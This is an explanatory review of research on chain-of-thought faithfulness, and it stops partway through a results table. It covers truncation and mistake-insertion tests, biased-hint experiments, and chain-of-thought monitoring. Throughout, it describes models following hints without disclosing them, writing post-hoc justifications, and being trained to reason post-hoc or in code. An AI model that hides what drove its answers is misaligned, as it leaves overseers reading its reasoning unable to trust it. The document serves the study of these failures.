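# Does chain-of-thought steer a reasoning model's answer or justify it afterwards?

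## Chain of thought and the two ways it can relate to an answer

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a large language model writes before its final answer, usually as a series of steps. Users first prompted models to write one with phrases like "Let's think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have also trained models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought without being asked. Writing a chain of thought raises accuracy on mathematics and other problems with many steps. The text also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many people read it that way. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model.

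A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it processes the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it. So when the model reaches the answer, its reasoning is part of its input. A sentence about the cash in a bank can raise the probability of the answer "bank" whether the user or the model wrote it.

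On long problems, the text also acts as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results move up the stack, and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. The model can return a late result to the bottom for more computation only by writing it out as a token and reading it in again, so a sufficiently long calculation has to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where a model writes out its reasoning when it doesn't strictly need to.

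Many questions are short enough to need no such memory. Barez and colleagues cite research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 inside its layers by combining a sort of lookup table with features that do addition. A model also runs the whole question through all its layers before it writes the first word of reasoning, so its activations (the internal numbers it computes) may already contain an answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, could detect a reasoning model's decision to call a tool, sometimes before the model had produced any reasoning tokens.

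### Guidance, disclosure and faithfulness

This leaves two questions about any chain of thought, which the literature often merges. The first is about *guidance*, or whether the chain of thought causally affects the final answer, so that the answer would have been different or less certain without it. The second is about *disclosure*, which papers often call verbalisation, or whether the chain of thought states the factors that affected the answer. Disclosure can fail in two ways, both of which appear in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026): the text may give reasons that played no part in the answer, or leave out reasons that did.

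Guidance can be described formally. Let *q* be the prompt, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the answer. In *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to be more faithful, the model first draws *c* from *p*(*c* | *q*) and then *y* from *p*(*y* | *q*, *c*). The prompt is still in the input when the model draws its answer, so it can affect the answer through the chain of thought or directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) criticizes tests that look only for agreement between the reasoning and the answer, because a model that takes the direct route may still write reasoning that agrees perfectly with its answer.

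Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, estimate the two routes separately. They add a biased hint to a question, meaning text that points to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. They collect the reasoning *c*ₕ that the model writes for the hinted prompt *q*ₕ. Then they mix the pieces and watch the probability *p* of the hinted answer, averaged over questions:

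- direct effect = *p*(*q*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*q*, *c*): the hint goes in, the old reasoning stays
- indirect effect = *p*(*q*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*q*, *c*): the hint stays out, the new reasoning goes in

Suppose an option has a probability of 5% with the original prompt and reasoning, and 40% when the reasoning is replaced with reasoning generated with the hint. The prompt still doesn't contain the hint, so the 35-point increase is the hint's indirect effect through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava tested a professor hint on three small instruction-tuned models, using only reasoning that their automatic judge said did not acknowledge the hint. The indirect effect still differed reliably from zero on every dataset, so reasoning can evidently transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. However, the judge detected only 31% of genuine acknowledgements, so some of the selected reasoning may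 have mentioned the professor.

*Faithfulness* means how well the chain of thought reflects the process behind the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges, so researchers use different proxies. That paper measures how much the text helps a second model predict the first one's answer to a similar question. *CASE* counts a decision as faithful only if the prompt influences the answer solely through the text, which is the strictest form of guidance. Studies with biased hints mostly test disclosure, counting a text as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues require sound steps, a conclusion that depends on them, and no relevant cause left out. A faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which of these tests produced it.

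*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that guidance can occur without disclosure, and disclosure without guidance. A question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, illustrates this. It asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. The options are bank, library, department store, mall and New York, and the official answer is bank.

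| Does the text move the answer? | Does it name what moved the answer? | The revolving door |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model starts with bank and department store about equally likely. It writes that a bank has cash to protect, and this point settles the answer on bank. |
| Yes | No | The prompt mentions a professor who favours "mall". The model writes a case for malls, which tips the answer to mall, and leaves the professor out. |
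| No | Yes | The model would answer bank at once, from an association between banks and security. It writes that banks are places with high security. |
| No | No | The model would answer bank at once, from the same association. It writes that revolving doors stop the spread of germs, then answers bank. |

The germs example comes from a real output in *PaceReasoner* (2026). The rest is illustration, including everything about what went on inside the model, which a reader of real output can't see. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes a three-sentence response that says the place should be one where security is a priority, a bank fits best, and so the answer is (a). This response could belong in any row. The model may have used these sentences to reach its answer, or it may have already settled on the answer through an association that the sentences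 describe. It may equally have followed a hint towards "bank", or memorised the test item, without saying so.

A model can write a decent case for almost any option, so fluency also doesn't show whether the reasoning steered the answer or justified it afterwards. *More Bias, Less Bias* (2025) includes a rationale for "mall" (controlling pedestrian traffic) and one for "New York" (security at the Empire State Building). In *FusionFactory* (2025), a model picks "department store" and explains fluently that revolving doors there control access and keep the indoor climate comfortable.

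### What "post-hoc" can mean

Researchers use "post-hoc" (after the fact) for at least three different claims. In the strict sense, *post-hoc rationalisation* means that the model already has its answer before it writes the reasoning, and the reasoning only supports that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". Researchers can also produce this behaviour deliberately. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on prompts that gave the answer and asked for plausible reasoning towards it.

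To show that an ordinary model's chain of thought justifies its answer afterwards, we need evidence from before the chain begins. A probe can provide some, and so can a forced answer, which the model gives when it must reply immediately. But a forced answer that matches the final one isn't proof, because, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out, the model may have considered alternatives in its reasoning and returned to its first answer.

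A model may also settle on an answer partway through its chain of thought. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) reproduces a six-step response to the revolving-door question. In the third step, the model identifies the bank as a likely candidate, and in the last three it dismisses the library, the shops and New York. If its answer stopped changing at step three, that step is the commitment point. The later steps are then post-hoc justification, though the earlier ones may well have guided the answer.

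In the remaining usage, post-hoc rationalisation means that something the text omits drove the answer. Barez and colleagues use the term when a model follows a hint without mentioning it, as reasoning models often do. This omission doesn't show whether the model settled on its answer before or after reasoning. A hint can shape the reasoning, and the reasoning can then shape the answer, without the hint being mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava measured indirect effects of this kind.

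People can't fully sort out these claims by reading the text. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. They judged over 300 unfaithful and attributed about 42% of those to post-hoc reasoning, meaning steps built backwards from a predetermined answer. Nearly all the others had steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. The experts agreed closely, but they could see only the text, so their labels record signs of rationalisation, such as one-sided explanation, and not when the model settled on its answer.

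### Three kinds of model and the training of DeepSeek-R1

How a model came to write its reasoning may affect what the reasoning does, so experiments usually distinguish three kinds.

- An *instruction-tuned model*, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has learned to follow instructions from examples and human feedback, without special training in long reasoning. It writes a chain of thought when the prompt asks for one.
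- An *RL-trained reasoning model*, such as DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, has learned through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful outputs, to reason at length before it answers. QwQ-32B's full recipe is not public, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues class it here because models of its type follow a recipe like R1's.
- A *distilled reasoning model*, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a smaller model that has learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one.

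The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that had so far only learned to predict text. For each training question the model wrote 16 responses. Simple rules then scored each one for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The algorithm compared each score *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group,

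*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and made responses with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely. No part of the reward judged the content of the reasoning. Even so, the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek started again from the base model, first training it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. A round of reinforcement learning followed, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and then a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. But the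 harmlessness reward and a reward for keeping to a single language did apply to the reasoning text, so it is only roughly true that R1 learned to write whatever led to right answers.

DeepSeek also chose the style of the examples, so a conversational phrase like "wait, let me check" is partly a product decision. R1 reasons in the first person because users find that more engaging, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes a warning that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users".

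DeepSeek trained the distilled versions differently, by fine-tuning six existing Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 or so samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. But reinforcement learning rewarded R1 for answers that its reasoning led to, while the distilled models learned to reproduce text that another model had written, so their reasoning text may not relate to the answer in the same way.

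Results for the distilled versions nevertheless often appear as results for R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is much harder to run. Short labels make this mistake easy. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on "DeepSeek-14B" and "DeepSeek-70B", whose sizes match two of the distilled models and not R1. Where a paper gives a parameter count, readers can use it to check whether a finding is about R1.

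### What is at stake for people who check models

Some developers and researchers read chains of thought, or have a second model read them, to catch a system before it does something harmful. Korbak and colleagues argue that this works best when the model needs the text to complete the task, because it then has to write out any plan that requires long reasoning where a monitor can read it. If the text doesn't guide the model's answer, harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the model is safe. A monitor may also miss the factor it was looking for if the text leaves out something that influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies it as a static sign and reports "no obstacles ahead", which leads engineers to debug the wrong fault.

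A monitor also has to understand what it reads. Li and colleagues gave a jury of language models some code, a model's security analysis of it and the reference answer. For "DeepSeek-14B", the jury's three-way verdict matched the human label in 42% of cases, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched in 53%. These figures don't measure whether the analyses were faithful.

There is nothing wrong with justifying a correct answer afterwards. If a model gets the answer at once and then gives a valid argument for it, the reader can check that argument, which is just as good as if it had come first. In the table's third row, the text even accurately explains why the model chose the bank. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know where revolving doors serve as a security measure, but one who wants to know whether the model would have dropped "bank" at a professor's suggestion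 has to change the prompt and see what it answers.

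## Truncating and corrupting the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

The most direct way to test whether a chain of thought guides an answer is to alter the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran an influential set of such experiments in 2023 and reported them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and was trained with human feedback. It predates today's reasoning models, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences. They took questions from eight multiple-choice tests, collected 100 chains of thought for each question, and altered them in four ways.

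### Four tests from 2023

In *early answering*, they cut each chain of thought after every sentence, and also before the first one, and asked the model for a forced answer at each cut. If the forced answer stops changing after the second sentence, the remaining sentences made no difference to it, and Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. (Later studies use similar cuts to plot a model's confidence step by step, or to find its commitment point.)

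In *adding mistakes*, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The first model then wrote the rest of the reasoning and answered. In one question, 30% of all "Huhulians" own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of all Huhulians own at least four TVs. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. With 24% changed to 20% in the reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and picked 4.67%. The error changed the answer, so the model had evidently used the reasoning.

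The other two tests examine whether a chain of thought could improve accuracy through something other than the reasoning it states. Its wording or punctuation might encode useful information that a human reader would miss. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task. A longer text also gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. To test whether this alone helps, they replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on some.

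Those results make two alternative explanations less likely, but they don't show how much the answers depend on the reasoning. To measure this, Lanham and colleagues turned the first two tests into scores. They plotted how often the model's answer matched its original one against the share of the chain they left intact, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the reasoning.

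| Test | Subject | Accuracy without and with CoT | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68%, 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71%, 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 59%, 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
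| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82%, 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder grade-school science | 88%, 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC (Easy) | Grade-school science | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests.

The amount CoT raised accuracy on a task did not reliably predict the task's scores on the truncation and corruption tests, so reasoning can evidently guide an answer without improving it. On LogiQA, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet LogiQA ranked second on both tests. The reasoning must have turned almost as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. On HellaSwag, it lowered overall accuracy.

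Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies most on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. To check, they compared how often models of different sizes give the same answer with and without a chain of thought, a measure that takes less compute. On seven of the eight tasks, the two answers matched more often for the 175-billion-parameter model than for a 13-billion-parameter one. On addition problems of controlled difficulty, they also matched more often for larger models and for easier sums. This fits their suspicion, since a larger model can do more of these problems without a chain of thought.

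Models smaller than 13 billion parameters didn't fit the trend. On six of the tasks they changed their answers less than the 13-billion-parameter model did, perhaps because they were too weak to make use of a chain of thought. A weak model may also appear to ignore its reasoning because it tends to pick option (A) whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on other model families and divided the score by a term that accounts for this habit. According to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law* (2026), small models then looked far less unfaithful, and the corrected score correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74). The corrected score may therefore measure how capable a model is more than how faithful its reasoning is.

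### Ignoring a mistake can be right

In the adding-mistakes test, a model that keeps its original answer scores as less faithful. The blogger nostalgebraist objects to this in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* with a thought experiment. A machine takes over a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then hands back control just as they are about to name the main language of Paris. Someone who cares about honesty would presumably say "French", but the experimenter would record them as unfaithful because only the false answer, "Italian", is consistent with the words the machine produced.

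A researcher who plants an error in a model's reasoning adds something the model wouldn't have written, and on an easy question the model may well have the right answer already. This makes Lanham and colleagues' result about model size less worrying to nostalgebraist, because more questions are easy for larger models. Text with planted errors is also unlike what a model normally writes, so researchers may learn little from its response about reasoning that nobody has tampered with.

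The same post questions whether reasoning has to determine the answer to be faithful. On an easy question, a single internal process may produce both the answer and an accurate description of how the model reached it, so the description would be faithful without having influenced the answer. An answer could also depend entirely on the text through a code hidden in it, in which case the visible argument would be misleading.

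The objection makes a convincing case that resisting a planted mistake is not clearly a defect, but it doesn't show that the text guided the answer. If a model answers "French" because it had that answer all along, the sentences before it made no difference, and nostalgebraist accepts that the model didn't really need a chain of thought in such a case. The objection is also weaker against early answering, which shortens the model's reasoning but adds nothing false to it.

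### Copying the answer from the last line

Many worked solutions end by stating the answer, and a model that reads one can simply copy it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) investigated how much this distorts corruption tests. The main experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with written solutions that typically end with "The answer is" and a number. Garcia put errors into only the first, middle or last third of these solutions and asked a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen 2.5-3B, for the answer.

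With the solution intact, the model got 97% right. Errors in the first or middle third made almost no difference, but errors in the last third cut accuracy to 21%. That drop depended mostly on the sentence that states the answer, so it doesn't show that the important reasoning happens at the end. When Garcia removed that sentence and kept all the reasoning, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points instead of 76. Errors in the middle third had the largest effect, lowering it by 6 points.

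A second experiment combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong last lines.

| Reasoning | Last line | Correct answers, Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct answers, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

As Garcia concludes, the last line clearly matters far more than the reasoning, but the reasoning still has an effect. When the last line is wrong, correct reasoning raises the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%.

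The position of the stated answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question. The effect also occurs with a model's own reasoning. When Garcia added a wrong last line to correct reasoning that Qwen 2.5-3B had written, the model followed that line 69% of the time.

Larger models mostly didn't follow the wrong last line. In matched tests, Qwen 2.5 followed it 59% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion, though Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time. The distilled reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed it 98% of the time, so training on R1's reasoning evidently hadn't trained it to check a stated answer against the steps before it.

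Garcia reported a similar test outside arithmetic, using 150 commonsense questions (social, temporal, spatial, causal and counterfactual). The answers were words or phrases, such as "grateful". Qwen 2.5-3B got 82% right with the full reasoning. Corrupting the last step, which states the answer, cut this to 29%, while corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect (83%). When the last line gave a wrong answer, the model followed it 76% of the time, compared with 63% in arithmetic. So the distortion isn't limited to arithmetic. However, the model got only 9% right from the question alone, so it rarely had the answer in advance. The test therefore provides little evidence about commonsense questions that a model can answer without reasoning.

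In another of Garcia's tests, the steps did produce the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own reasoning on GSM8K, and Garcia cut it off after each step and forced an answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Once the text states the answer, though, the model can copy it without going back over the steps, so a test that edits a finished solution mostly measures copying. Errors in the steps did lower accuracy when there was no stated answer to copy. On 60 synthetic problems whose solutions define the quantities at the start and never restate the answer, errors in the first third cut the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80% to 3%.

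Garcia presents one comparison as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, but Garcia kept the text after the planted mistake fixed. Lanham and colleagues let the model write the rest of the reasoning, including the last line, so an early error could carry through to the stated answer. They had also recognized part of the problem, and decided against paraphrasing whole chains of thought because the final steps almost always state the answer. Garcia's results count most heavily against studies that edit a finished text and leave the last line in place.

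For such studies, Garcia recommends three controls: measure accuracy from the question alone, report where the text states the answer, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. But removing the answer line can itself distort the model's answers. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers.

### Changing digits in a sum

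Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested individual steps in a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They chose the addition of three-digit numbers because the model might manage it without writing any steps, which leaves open whether it uses the ones it writes. They put the reasoning for 256 sums into the same layout. For 123 + 456, it would split 456 into 400, 50 and 6 and continue:

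123 + 400 = 523, 523 + 50 = 573, 573 + 6 = 579. So the sum is 579.

They then changed a digit and looked at the next number the model produced. For example, if the second 523 becomes 623, the model should write 673 next if it uses the text, and 573 if it gets the number some other way. Averaged across steps, the model followed the changed digit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

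Kang and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of real calculation and post-hoc justification. But their appendix shows that the result depends heavily on whether the copies of a number in the text match. In the example, 523 appears twice, first as a result and then at the start of the next step. The model used the altered number 21.1% of the time when they changed only the second copy, and every time when they changed both copies to the same number. Similarly, the final answer never changed when they altered only the last copy of the sum in the reasoning, but it changed 99.2% of the time when they altered the last two.

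So the model was certainly using the text. When two copies of a number disagreed, it often relied on something else, and Kang and colleagues think it worked out the right number from the original question. They call this a clear case of justification, but it could equally be a sensible way to handle an apparent typo.

In the next experiment, they let the model continue freely after the change. Two people sorted 60 of the continuations into four kinds, and a language model then labelled all 3,072.

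| Kind | What happens after the error | Labelled by people | Labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The model points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | The model carries the error into a wrong final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | The model adds an unnecessary step that leads back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | The model carries the error through the steps but then gives the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

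The 60 continuations came from only five sums, so the last column probably gives a better idea of the overall rates. Kang and colleagues count correction and follow-through as signs of reasoning, and recovery and override as signs of justification. Override is the more persuasive sign of justification. In one example, the steps add up to 601, but the model then gives the correct sum, 901, which doesn't follow from anything it has just written.

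It is less clear what a model's recovery from an altered step shows. In the sum 252 + 175, the altered text had the model adding 500, and it continued by subtracting 325. The model may already have had the total and worked towards it, but it could also have found 325 by subtracting the question's 175 from 500, which doesn't require the total.

Corrections are ambiguous too. The model may have checked the step and found the error, or it may already have had the right answer and changed the step to reach it. Kang and colleagues point out that corrections also reveal a flaw in the adding-mistakes test. A model that openly corrects a mistake ends up with its original answer, so it gets the same score as a model that ignored its reasoning.

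### Interference can change how the model computes

The corrections suggest that the model often detects a planted error. Kang and colleagues asked whether it then computes the answer differently, in which case the test would change what it is supposed to measure. They investigated this mainly at the second addition, 523 + 50 in the example.

First they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal state for the number, one layer at a time, with the state that a different number would have produced. At layers 5 to 19, the model mostly followed the change. At earlier or later layers, it mostly wrote the original number. They suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, and that a change made after this check affects the output unless the model has already computed its next number.

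The other experiment used attention patterns, which show how much information a model draws from each earlier token. Kang and colleagues recorded the patterns from 20 other sums with no errors, then forced the model to use them while it processed the altered sums. It followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% with its own patterns. The figure was 14.7% in a control that used patterns from 20 altered sums. Apparently the model draws less on a number that looks wrong. So at this step, changing a number makes the model seem to rely on its written reasoning less than it does when nothing is wrong.

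Kang and colleagues also tried to find out how the model marks a number as suspect. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's activations that makes it backtrack more, which they treat as a measure of doubt. Subtracting this direction raised the rate at which the model followed the changed number from 21.1% to 56.6%. But the activations for changed numbers didn't point noticeably further in this direction than those for ordinary ones, so they regard the question as unsettled.

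These results are strongest for one step in one simple task. At the step where the model first restates the finished sum, forcing either kind of attention pattern made it follow the change less often. Kang and colleagues suspect that forcing a pattern can itself damage the model's calculations.

Kang and colleagues' appendix includes results for "DeepSeek-R1", but the model was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled reasoning model. It followed changed digits considerably more often than GPT-OSS-20B did, and they suggest that its heavy training on mathematics may be the reason. At most steps, it either nearly always followed the change or nearly always wrote the original number. The layout of the reasoning may explain part of the difference between the models. The distilled model added the hundreds, tens and units separately before combining them, and GPT-OSS-20B also showed this nearly all-or-nothing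 pattern at most steps when different prompts changed its layout. Kang and colleagues don't report layer or attention experiments on the distilled model, so it isn't clear whether interference changes its computation too.

### A model trained to reason post-hoc

With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether a chain of thought is post-hoc, so there is no way to check whether a test is right. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* gets around this by training models to have known faults and seeing which measurements detect them. The researchers fine-tuned an open reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on three kinds of puzzle: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest "island" of 1s in a grid. They picked puzzles that another small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve more than 90% of the time with a chain of thought and less than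 20% of the time without one.

The post-hoc version learned from prompts that already gave the answer. A second version learned to write its reasoning in a code, and a third learned to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before giving the right answer.

The researchers then measured how the probability of the model's answer changed when they removed the reasoning (a metric they call Necessity), reworded it (Paraphrasability), or replaced it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length (Substantivity). If *p* is the probability of the answer with the original reasoning and *p*₀ is the probability without any, then

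Necessity = (log *p* − log *p*₀) / −(log *p* + log *p*₀).

If the probability is 90% with the reasoning and 10% without it, Necessity is about 0.91. If the two probabilities are equal, Necessity is 0, meaning the reasoning made no difference.

Necessity detected the post-hoc model, and the gap in Necessity between that model and the original grew during training. Scores on the other two metrics aren't predictable for post-hoc reasoning, because a model that doesn't need its reasoning may or may not be affected when strange text replaces it. Paraphrasability detected the coded reasoning, and Substantivity detected the irrelevant reasoning, although some of these signals were weak or faded during training.

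This was a fairly easy test case for the Necessity metric, because the researchers left the answer in the prompt when they removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, so the model only had to repeat it. An ordinary model isn't given the answer, and may lean only vaguely towards one before it starts to write. Removing the reasoning may also disrupt some models simply because they were always trained with it, which would make the reasoning look more necessary than it is. A low Necessity score, like Lanham and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without a chain of thought, shows only that the model could have answered without its reasoning.

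### What a changed or unchanged answer shows

If altering the text changes the answer, the text can affect the answer. But the model may have copied an answer stated in the text, as in Garcia's experiments, rather than used the reasoning. The text also may not give the real reasons. The reasoning that passed on a professor's hint in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, apparently without mentioning it, could do well on every test of this kind. The interference itself may also create the effect. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered a model's internal state and activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

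An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because post-hoc rationalisation is only one of several explanations. The model may have detected the error and corrected it, with or without writing the correction down. It may also have found the same information elsewhere, such as in the question, another copy of the number or the last line.

Forcing the model to answer without reasoning shows whether it could have had its answer in advance. Qwen 2.5-3B got only 6% of GSM8K problems right from the question alone, so post-hoc rationalisation can't explain most of its correct answers on that benchmark. Changing every copy of a number at once shows whether the model uses that number, and reading what the model writes next shows whether it corrected the error openly.

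Recording only the final choice can also hide part of the effect. Kang and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind each number their model wrote and found that the original and altered numbers often both had substantial probability. They concluded that most steps were partly calculation and partly justification. Similarly, a model might give "bank" a probability of 55% without its reasoning and 95% with it. The reasoning would have guided the answer by making it more certain, but a test that records only the chosen option would find no change.

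## Biased hints: how DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models respond

Kang and colleagues found that changing a model's reasoning can change how the model computes its answer. Tests with biased hints avoid this problem by changing only the question, so the model writes all of the reasoning itself. Because researchers added the hint, they know one thing that influenced the answer and can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. These tests measure whether the model discloses that influence, and provide less evidence about whether its reasoning steers the answer.

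Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed a model example questions with the options reordered so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, this reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models argued for the wrong answers in detail without mentioning the pattern.

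### The paired-prompt test

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a version of the test that works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a biased hint towards a different option.
3. Keep only the questions where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Have a second language model read the chain of thought behind each switched answer and judge whether it says the hint was the reason.

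One test question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly answers "Mississippian", but switches to "Hohokam" when told that a Stanford professor prefers it. The model counts as disclosing the hint if it writes in its chain of thought that Mississippian fits best but the professor's choice deserves respect, and not if it only writes that the Hohokam built the mounds.

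The test produces two separate rates:

- following rate = answers that switch to the hinted option ÷ questions where the first answer was a different option
- disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning gives the hint as the reason ÷ all switched answers

The disclosure rate is the share of hint-driven switches that a model discloses, so it doesn't measure how often the model follows hints. Multiplying the rate at which it follows them by the share of switches it doesn't disclose gives how often a hint changes the answer without the reader learning about it.

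Some answers would switch without any hint, because models pick their words partly at random and react to small changes in the prompt. No chain of thought should credit the hint for such a switch, so including these cases makes the disclosure rate too low. Chen, Benton and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, correct for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Let *n* be the number of options, *p* the share of answers that switch to the hinted option, and *q* the share that switch to any other option. If random switches fall evenly on the options, a share *q*/(*n* − 2) moves to each of the other options by chance, and the same share moves to the hinted one. The fraction of switches that the hint really caused is then

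*α* = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*),

and the corrected score is the disclosure rate divided by *α*, up to a maximum of 100%.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. After the hint, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 60 switch to one of the two remaining options. In 68 of the 200 switches to the hinted option, the chain of thought gives the hint as the reason, so the raw disclosure rate is 34%. The 60 other switches average 30 per option, which suggests that about 30 of the 200 were also due to chance. So *α* = 1 − 0.06 / (2 × 0.2) = 0.85, and the corrected score is 34% / 0.85 = 40%, or 68 out of 170.

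The assumption that random switches fall evenly is only approximate, since a wavering model probably switches between the options it finds most plausible. Chua and Evans measured chance switching directly by replacing the hint with the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:". R1's answer changed 1.3% of the time with this phrase, whereas the professor hint switched 18.7% of its answers, so chance could explain at most about 7% of those switches.

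*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) takes a third approach, sampling each question hundreds of times with and without a hint on three small reasoning models. This can reveal changes in an answer's probability that a single pair of answers would miss.

### R1 compared with ordinary models

Chua and Evans tested three reasoning models and seven ordinary models on MMLU questions. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base model. All the models wrote a chain of thought before answering.

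| Hint | R1 follows | R1 discloses | V3 follows | V3 discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the option | 18.7% | 59.4% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
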